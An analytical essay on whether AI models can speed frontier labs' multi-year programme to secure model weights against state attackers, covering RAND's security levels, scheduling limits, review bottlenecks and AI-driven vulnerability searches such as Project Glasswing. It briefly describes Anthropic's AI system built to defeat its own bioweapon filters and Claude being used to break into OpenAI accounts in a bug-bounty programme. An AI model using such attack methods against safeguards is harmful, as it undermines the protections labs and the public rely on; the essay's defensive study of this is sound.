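# Whether AI can shorten the years frontier labs need to secure their models

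## What labs must build to protect their models, and why it is expected to take years

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computers can run the model.

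Keeping that file from criminals takes good corporate security, but keeping it from the intelligence service of a major power also takes different software, different buildings, chips with features that manufacturers have yet to build, and staff who accept vetting and supervision. This programme is the lab's security build-out, and the people who have planned it in most detail expect it to take years. Much of it is hardening, which means changing a system so that it offers an attacker fewer or weaker ways in. Because AI models can now write and audit software, labs may be able to give part of this work to the models they want to protect.

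### What a thief would get

Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, a US research organisation with long ties to national security, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Both models are now old, but they illustrate the gap between the two costs. To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure it had before training. RAND thought an attacker might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

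A lab can watch what customers do with a model and cut them off because the model runs on the lab's machines, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk, that whoever holds the weights can also remove the safety training.

A state that stole a frontier model could wipe out what *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes as potentially years of technological advantage. The worry that drives most of the planning is that a state could copy a model that can do AI research by itself and use it to speed up its own AI programme. More recently, on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A state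 that stole those discoveries could in theory read encrypted messages it has already collected.

Even if China soon catches up and has little reason to steal models, Thiergart argued, it would still have a reason to sabotage them. If two countries are about equally advanced when AI research begins to automate itself, each gains a lot by quietly damaging the other's models, and the side that loses a few weeks may never recover. Defences therefore have to keep attackers from altering the weights as well as from copying them.

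The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

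There is better evidence that somebody wants the capabilities. Three US agencies said in September 2026 that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation requires no break-in and produces only an imitation, so it is evidence of little besides motive. Former officials had already told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The labs seem to take the threat seriously. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

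### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and the labs. It listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, including password cracking, bribery, tampering with suppliers and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five numbered classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the class with the same number.

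| Class | Typical operation | Level | What the level promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, or untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1 | Likely thwarts them |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Likely thwarts them |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies, which can run over 100 a year | SL4 | Likely thwarts most |
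| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, so the same agency counts as OC4 on an ordinary operation and OC5 when its government wants one target above all others. The level of security a lab needs therefore depends on how badly some state wants its model. RAND also makes a weaker claim for the highest security level, saying only that it would "plausibly" stop the attacks it is meant to stop.

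In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume that an OC5 attack is comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also assume that a state backs the operation with infrastructure and access it has built up over decades.

Such an attacker has a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. Ordinary security relies heavily on installing updates, and no update exists for a flaw the maker doesn't know about. RAND's example was OpenSSL, a program that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. It had 21 high-severity flaws reported in nine years, and attackers often find such flaws years before anyone reports them. A lab facing OC5 should therefore assume that the attacker already has several ways through its standard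 software.

RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The SL5 list is a compromise between those views, and no one has tested it against a real OC5 attacker.

### What changes between SL3 and SL5

Even SL3 is designed for an attacker who has got into some of the lab's systems or works at the lab. Its main defense is to reduce the attack surface, meaning all the points an attacker could target. SL5 takes this much further.

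At SL3, code that touches the weights should include as little outside code as possible. At SL5, RAND would accept software only from the lab or an extremely reliable source. The 2026 draft specifies a weight enclave, a small and very restricted part of the network where the weights are in use, and nothing runs there until the lab has tested and cryptographically signed it. Labs build on a great deal of other people's software (their dependencies), so someone has to review that code, replace it or do without it.

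SL3 lets authorised staff work with the weights through an interface that makes copying hard. SL5 puts the weights on an isolated network with no outside connection, and Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The limit works because the weights are so large. If the only way out carries one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months, which gives the defenders a long time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it incredibly useful, while others thought it would do little to stop thieves and a lot of harm to legitimate work.

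SL3 requires buildings to have guards or locks at all times, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters. The draft borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold classified material. Hardware requirements rise from security-minded purchasing at SL3 to formal verification of key components at SL5, meaning a computer-checked mathematical proof that a circuit meets its written specification. An SL3 lab runs a programme to spot employees who might turn against it. At SL5, under the draft, even people in the highest vetting tier are not allowed to be alone in the most sensitive areas.

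For testing, SL3 requires red-teaming, in which an elite outside team attacks the lab with its permission and can see all its designs and code. An SL5 lab must also look for zero-days itself, ideally finding them before a foreign agency does.

RAND also called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with a 50% chance of breaching each layer would get through two layers one time in four and eight layers one time in 256. These odds hold only if the layers share no weakness, such as an administrator's password or a piece of software, and making eight layers independent takes a lot of engineering.

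A lab also cannot make up for a gap in one area by excelling in another. Even perfect code would not stop an attacker from bribing a technician. So even if AI turns out to be very good at the software part, labs will still need to close the gaps in other areas.

### Why the work takes years

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible." Some of the necessary products did not exist, including a specialised secure device for serving a model to customers. RAND expected that labs would need help from the national security community and that some of the efforts might take years. It recommended that a lab needing to climb several levels quickly start the slow measures from the higher levels early, while working through the lower levels.

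The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has turned that advice into a programme. It brings together lab security staff, government specialists and data centre operators, and Thiergart is one of its leaders. The group published its draft standard in March 2026. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028/2029 and to let labs activate it within six months of choosing to. The group's earlier project description, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gave three to six months.

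The plan separates preparing for SL5 from operating at SL5 because researchers work more slowly on an isolated network, and a lab that accepts this while its rivals don't will fall behind. The Task Force therefore wants labs to prepare now but wait to operate at SL5 until they need to.

A lab can move to SL5 quickly only if the slow work is finished before it decides to. The draft therefore starts with measures that have long lead times, meaning they take a long time to go from decision to use. It lists construction, hardware procurement and building organisational capability. Security features in AI chips take years to develop, and a lab has to approach the chip maker while the design can still change. A lab that decided in January 2028 to move to SL5 could reach it by July if its buildings and chips were ready, but would otherwise have years of work left.

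The schedule is tight even if everything goes to plan. The draft's main use case is a lab close to fully automating its own AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, the early end of the SL5 Task Force's own window. The Task Force has said that, on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Some of the work also depends on breakthroughs that the draft says may never come. For example, nobody yet knows how to reliably detect training data that a skilled adversary has poisoned.

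### Where the labs stand now

No lab has published an independent audit against RAND's scale, so estimates of the labs' security levels are informed guesses. In May 2025, by her own estimate, Thiergart put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. An undated post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, tentatively placed OpenAI slightly above SL2 and accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2. It called it "very implausible" that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could stop a motivated thief without state backing.

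The 2026 estimates are a little higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated the frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with part of another, because Anthropic limits outgoing data in its network while SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware. It also lists several security lapses. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system at Anthropic revealed the company's Mythos Preview model early, and later that month the source code of its Claude Code application became public by mistake. In April outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. None of these lapses required a spy agency's capabilities, though gaining access to a model is different from copying its weights.

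The newest figures come from a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed that security assessments put both companies at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". This evidence is thin too, since Faisal traces the rating to two unnamed people and Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

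Still, Anthropic doesn't claim to be much higher. Its published safety policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), aimed to stop criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, which is roughly SL3. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day attacks out of scope. He reports that it also called the company's own security not good enough for models as capable as its own, and said no frontier developer meets that bar. An admission against interest is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, and here the two roughly agree. The best estimate is that the leading labs are at SL3 or slightly below, two full levels short of what the Task Force wants available by 2028/2029.

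*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies. The labs' own AI models may also help. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart mentioned that somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron took over two OpenAI employee accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). This is probably the same break-in covered by *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), which reported in September that outsiders in a bug-hunting programme had used Anthropic's Claude to break in.

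A lab can use the same kind of model on its own systems first, then have it fix the weaknesses it finds. How much of the build-out could the labs' models do this way, and would the whole programme finish sooner?

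## What it means to shorten a security programme

The claim that AI will speed up a lab's security work can mean four different things: the lab needs fewer hours of human labour, its engineers get more done per day, the whole programme finishes earlier, or it finishes before the lab needs the protection. Most of the published evidence concerns labour and daily output.

A company can do well on one of them and badly on another. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, reported in October 2026 that the company had built an AI system to attack the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with outsiders who had tried to beat the same filters for cash rewards, the system won 23 and tied one. It needed one or two days, while the outsiders had needed weeks to months, which is a large gain in daily output. Yet in May the company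 had written that it doubted isolated networks, which SL5 requires, were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon, but it had put other work ahead of the matching physical security.

AI can also bring forward the date by which a lab needs protection. Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large research teams in fields including AI. A model good enough to do a lab's security work can probably speed up its research too, so the lab would sooner have the models that states most want to steal. If AI takes six months off the security programme and twelve months off the research, the lab will be less well protected when it has those models than it would have been without AI's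 help.

Saving labour can still improve security without changing any date, by making it practical to adopt measures that hardly anyone uses now because they take so much human attention. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an early statement of the optimistic view from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was mostly about such measures. Its examples included having an AI look at every command an employee types, and writing permission rules so detailed that few companies bother with them today. Redwood thought this might greatly reduce the danger from insiders, but did not consider it conclusive evidence that SL5 would be easy.

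### The case in four premises

The argument that AI will bring the finishing date forward needs four premises:

1. Much of the build-out is software and other work that people do at a desk.
2. AI does that work much faster than people do.
3. Labs can check and deploy the results at the same pace.
4. The remaining steps do not set the finishing date.

If only 1 and 2 are true, a lab accumulates code and configuration files that it can't yet use. If 3 is also true, it gets finished software sooner. The whole programme ends earlier only if 4 is true as well, and even then it may end too late.

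RAND's list of attacks gives a rough check on premise 1. Of the 38 ways to get at a model's weights, 20 go through ordinary software, passwords and settings, or through the AI software itself. The other 18 are mostly break-ins, bribery and blackmail, compromised suppliers, and various kinds of eavesdropping. So engineers can work on a little over half the list from their desks. But this count doesn't show how long each defence takes, and the balance shifts from SL4 upwards, where RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points and wants hardware to enforce the protection.

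The relevant evidence for premise 2 is AI's record of finding and repairing flaws in real programs, moving old code into languages that prevent common memory errors, proving programs correct and writing access rules. Premise 3 depends on how quickly people can review that output, how long fixes take to reach the machines that need them, and how far anyone can trust AI to check AI. Premise 4 depends on how long builders, chip makers and the people who vet staff take. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft starts with these slow items, say that good enough vetting may require new legal authority from the government.

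### When each task waits for the one before

Part of any security programme is a chain. Engineers cannot test a system that nobody has built, or build one that nobody has designed. If AI speeds up only some of the links, the others limit the gain. Gene Amdahl, a computer scientist, made this argument about computers in 1967, and the formula now known as Amdahl's law is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

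Here p is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated tasks, and s is how many times faster those tasks now run. The result is how many times faster the whole chain runs.

Suppose a chain of tasks takes 20 months, and AI does 14 months' worth of them, or 70%, ten times faster. Those tasks then take 1.4 months and the rest still take six, so the whole chain takes 7.4 months, which is 2.7 times faster. If AI did the same tasks a hundred times faster, the chain would still take just over six months. However fast AI did them, the chain could not become more than about 3.3 times faster.

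A manager can easily get p wrong, because the formula needs a share of elapsed time and a manager is more likely to know the share of labour. The two can differ widely because much of a long lead time is waiting. An electrical transformer might need a week of the lab's work and eighteen months in a factory's queue. If software makes up 70% of a lab's engineering hours but only 30% of the elapsed time, doing the software work ten times faster makes the chain only about 1.4 times as fast.

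### When several tracks run at once

A whole build-out has more than one chain of tasks, because a lab can write software while builders work on a data centre and a chip maker works on its next design. The finishing date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling advice from the US government's audit office, also defines float, the slack in the shorter chains, as the time a task can slip before it delays the finish.

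In an invented example, a lab starts four tracks on the same day: software (24 months), vetting staff (12), a new building (30) and new chips (36). Once all four are done, it needs another 6 months to put everything together and test it. The chips take longest, so the programme takes 42 months. If AI did the software ten times faster, that track would take under two and a half months. The programme would still take 42 months, because the chips would still take 36 and the software was already due to finish a year before them.

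The result changes if the lab has already started the slow tracks or doesn't need them. All figures are in months, and the finishing times include the 6 months of integration.

| Invented case | Software | Vetting | Building | Chips | Finish without AI | Finish with software ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tracks start now | 24 | 12 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 42 |
| Building and chips under way | 24 | 12 | 12 left | 18 left | 30 | 24 |
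| No new building or chips | 24 | 12 | none | none | 30 | 18 |

If the building and chips are already under way, software takes the longest, and AI brings the finish forward by six months before the chips become the limit. If the target requires no new building or chips, AI saves a year before vetting becomes the limit. The same tenfold speed-up therefore saves nothing, six months or a year, depending on what the target requires and how early the lab ordered its slow items.

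A tenfold speedup is also far more than the lab can use. When the chips are still 18 months away, the software work only has to go a third faster for the lab to gain the full six months. When there are no chips or building to wait for, doubling the speed is enough. The finishing date therefore depends less on exactly how fast AI programs than on whether the slow tracks have started.

AI could still help in the 42-month case, in two ways the table leaves out. Integration is on the critical path in every case, so if AI halved the time it takes, every programme would finish three months earlier. Software projects also overrun. If the software took 40 months instead of 24, the 42-month programme would take 46, and using AI to finish the software early would protect a lab against that delay.

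Real labs could be in any of these cases. RAND's SL3 list includes guards, locks and extensive monitoring but no new kind of building or chip, so a lab completing SL3 is close to the case with neither. A lab that wants SL5 and has not yet talked to a builder or a chip maker is in the 42-month case, whatever its actual durations are. Even optimistic forecasts allow for some of this delay. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, assumes superhuman AI at cybersecurity and a top-priority government effort, and still estimates that going from SL3 to SL5 would take about a year.

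### What happened when programmers sped up

Premises 2 and 3 imply that a company whose programmers start using AI should soon produce much more finished software. Two 2026 studies tested this, though neither covered security work specifically.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code. The developers reached the goal in the tenth month, going from about 21 pull requests each per month to 44.

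To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after taking up the tools, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate, a cautious one, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose only about 12% when developers started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came over months of use. Developers were active about one more day a month than before, so the company got more output but did not save labour.

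The gain also varied with the age of the code. AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. The result is still discouraging for labs, because much of what they have to harden, such as operating systems and encryption libraries, is old code.

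The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so reviewers could not keep up. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. When people did review AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get through than others. The company kept its pace by letting AI review AI-written changes, and the share of pull requests that AI reviewers covered rose from 19% to 84%.

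Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects. The measure is even cruder for security, because a vulnerability can sit in working code for years before anyone notices it. A software company can reasonably accept that risk in a customer-support product, but a lab defending its model weights against a state has much less reason to. The SL5 draft would require the lab to test and sign every program that runs near the weights.

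The estimates also come from only one company. It set no limit on spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. But the newest model its developers could have used was Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and labs now have stronger ones.

Public AI projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but that gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may be due more to who uses AI than to how people treat AI's code. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators",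 the rate was below 30%, but it had been only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and using it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked work through to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each person who took up an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Together, the AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

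The difference between 180% and 30% somewhat exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, points out that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, the comparison is 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a large difference.

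Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps that come after the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and later human work is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing to match it, and above one, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing. If the elasticity σ is below one and the human effort stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the next stage's output by no more than this factor:

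(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the weight of code in producing that output. At σ = 0.5 the expression becomes 1/(1 − θ), which has the same form as the ceiling in Amdahl's law. At the measured σ of 0.25 the ceiling is lower. For θ = 0.7 it is about 1.5, compared with 3.3 under Amdahl's law.

A lab doesn't have to keep its human effort fixed. It can move people from writing code to reviewing it, as Demirer recommends in Eastwood's article, or give more of the reviewing to AI. Releases are also an imperfect measure of security work, since a hobbyist can leave a finished program unreleased for months, while a lab with a fix for a serious hole has a strong reason to install it quickly. Even so, both studies support premise 2, at least for newer code, much better than premise 3, and the company that did keep pace did so by having people check less.

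### Whether a half-secured lab is safer

A lab that finishes its software early may still benefit while it waits years for its building. But RAND warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, and that applies here because different attacks are often independent paths to the same file. If a less secure copy of the weights exists, a thief can take that one, however well the main copy is defended.

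Partial hardening raises an attacker's costs, but only up to the price of the next-cheapest route. Suppose, with invented figures, that a thief could get the weights through software for $2 million, by bribing an employee for $5 million, or by breaking into the building for $20 million. If the lab hardens its software until that route costs $50 million, the thief switches to bribery and pays $5 million. Any work on software beyond the point where that route costs $5 million is wasted until the lab also makes bribery more expensive.

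How much this helps depends on the attacker. RAND judged that eight of the 38 attacks it listed are probably infeasible for criminals and other attackers below OC4, but feasible for states. Criminals who can no longer get in through software therefore have fewer alternatives than states do, and some will move on to an easier target.

A state with a top-priority operation won't move on to an easier target, and the usual cost estimates overstate what it pays. RAND gives the example of an estimate that buying or developing a way to break in through the Chrome browser costs $500,000. A state that already has the flaw, the staff and the infrastructure pays much less each time it uses them, so a defence that looks expensive to overcome may add little to its costs. Repairing a flaw that the state has been saving does waste the money it spent finding it, which is a good reason to have AI search old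 code. But a state with up to $1 billion for the operation can afford to try another route.

Partial hardening does more when different routes to stealing a model share a step that the lab can block. A bribed technician and a hacker both have to get a very large file out of the lab, so a limit on outgoing data stops both. A lab that can finish only part of its programme early would do well to start with such measures.

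Anthropic's roadmap also describes security as "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link", and concludes that the company has to get a large number of small things right. AI is rather well suited to this, because an inexpensive model can check thousands of small things every day. Lapses at the company in 2026 involved things of this kind, including a misconfigured website system and a contractor's access. AI can't do the same for physical and personnel weaknesses, such as an unshielded wall or a technician in debt.

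### A moving target

Attackers have the same AI tools as defenders. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that any model that can find and fix flaws can also exploit them, because both take the same knowledge. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread. A defence that was strong enough when a lab planned it may therefore be too weak by the time it is finished.

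A lab's use of AI also gives it more to defend. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of the changes. RAND's main advice for SL3 is to reduce what attackers can target. If a lab's models add code near the weights, the lab has to secure that code too, which would add to the 24 months of software work in the invented schedule before AI saved any time.

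## Finding and fixing flaws in a lab's code and dependencies

AI has probably sped up the search for flaws in code more than any other security job. A lab that wants to reach SL5 has to search both its own software and its dependencies. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to look for such flaws. The search soon turned up more flaws than people could repair. An attacker can still use a flaw that a lab has found but not yet fixed, so the time saved depends on the repairs as well as the search.

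### How an AI audit works

The simplest audit is to ask one coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository, the store that holds a project's code. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites and online services, started this way. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a single session in a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of what an attacker could target. One reason is that source code quickly fills a model's context window, the limit on how much text it can work with at once. The agent then has to condense its notes to continue, and can lose earlier findings. An agent also pursues one idea at a time, whereas a thorough search consists of thousands of narrow investigations, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the program. At a tenth of a percent per session, a full search would take at least a thousand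 sessions, even if none of them overlapped.

Cloudflare therefore built a harness, software that divides a job among many agents and passes results between them. It used the harness with Mythos Preview on its own code and on open-source projects it depends on.

The first agent maps the code. It reads the repository from the top down, gives each subsystem to a helper, and writes a document explaining how to build the program, where outside input enters and which parts trust each other. It also writes the first list of tasks, each pairing one kind of attack with a hint about where to look, such as command injection (tricking a program into running an attacker's text as a command) in a particular function.

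About fifty hunter agents then search for flaws at the same time, each with a few helpers. They can compile and run code in a scratch area. When a hunter finds a possible flaw, it writes an input that should trigger it, runs the program, and revises its hypothesis if nothing goes wrong. Hunters also flag the areas they covered badly, and the harness sends those back for another pass. Without that step, the model tends to favour the kinds of attack that have already worked.

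Next, a separate agent with different instructions re-reads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report new flaws. Cloudflare needed this stage because a model told to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words like "potentially". Cloudflare found that having one agent challenge another's findings reduced false alarms far more than telling a single agent to be careful. False alarms were still more common in languages such as C and C++, where the programmer manages memory.

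The harness then merges findings that have the same root cause. When a shared library has a confirmed flaw, a separate agent for each program that uses the library traces whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code. Cloudflare considers this tracing stage the most important. If the input can reach the flaw, the harness creates new hunting tasks in the exposed program. A final agent writes up each finding in a fixed format so that engineers can query the results.

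Tracing would help a lab decide which dependencies to worry about first, but the lab would have to trace more than input from outside its systems, which is what Cloudflare traces. A lab facing OC5 should assume that the attacker may already control an employee's account or a machine on the internal network, and could reach much more of the code from there. The lab also can't safely ignore minor flaws. Cloudflare found that earlier models could spot many of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but that Mythos Preview was much better at combining several small ones into a serious attack.

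### What the searches have turned up

The best earlier baseline is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. Together, the systems found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152.

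The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. The C result comes from a small sample, but it matters because most operating systems and encryption libraries are written in C.

The contest was easier than a real audit in two ways. First, every scored program came with small test programs that feed input to chosen parts of the code, which gave the systems a place to start. Second, a patch counted if it removed the flaw and kept the program working. Nobody had to install it or persuade a busy maintainer to accept it.

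Nine months later the searches were far larger. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Another flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to use it to forge security certificates, which could make a fake bank website look genuine.

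Firefox allows a rough comparison between two models on the same program. An audit with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla hadn't seen any among them that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The gain was in speed, which is what premise 2 requires, so I would call premise 2 settled for the search itself.

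### From a known flaw to an installed fix

After someone finds a flaw, people have to triage it, which means reproducing it, deciding whether it is real and how serious it is, and checking that nobody has already fixed it. Someone then writes a patch and runs regression tests to see whether the change has broken anything that used to work. The project then releases a new version, which every user has to install.

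In Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, flaws accumulated at each step between detection and patching. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these serious flaws. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

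Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, also already had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

It also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been patched. If so, it is too low, because it leaves out the slowest cases, which were still unpatched.

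The first reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by May. Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the programme gives figures for 2 November, and Coopersmith (2026) preserved the matching figures from May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Both sets of figures cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
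| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every additional patch. At about 100 patches a month, their average since May, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true upper limit may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.

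VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes rather than 629, with just 15 since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compares the two counts and finds that VulnCheck used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 is the number of flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. It also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The larger number is the better measure of patches, though it doesn't measure how many users have installed them.

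VulnCheck's claim about triage is better supported. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws by November, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. The firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but that rate can't be assumed for the other 31,590. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic started a service in October that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, and by then it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that asked for them. This gets reports out faster by moving the triage to the maintainers.

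Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Experts have searched curl's code for years, so few easy flaws remain and false alarms make up more of what a scanner reports. A lab should expect the same as its own code gets cleaner, with each further audit finding fewer real flaws and requiring more checking for each one.

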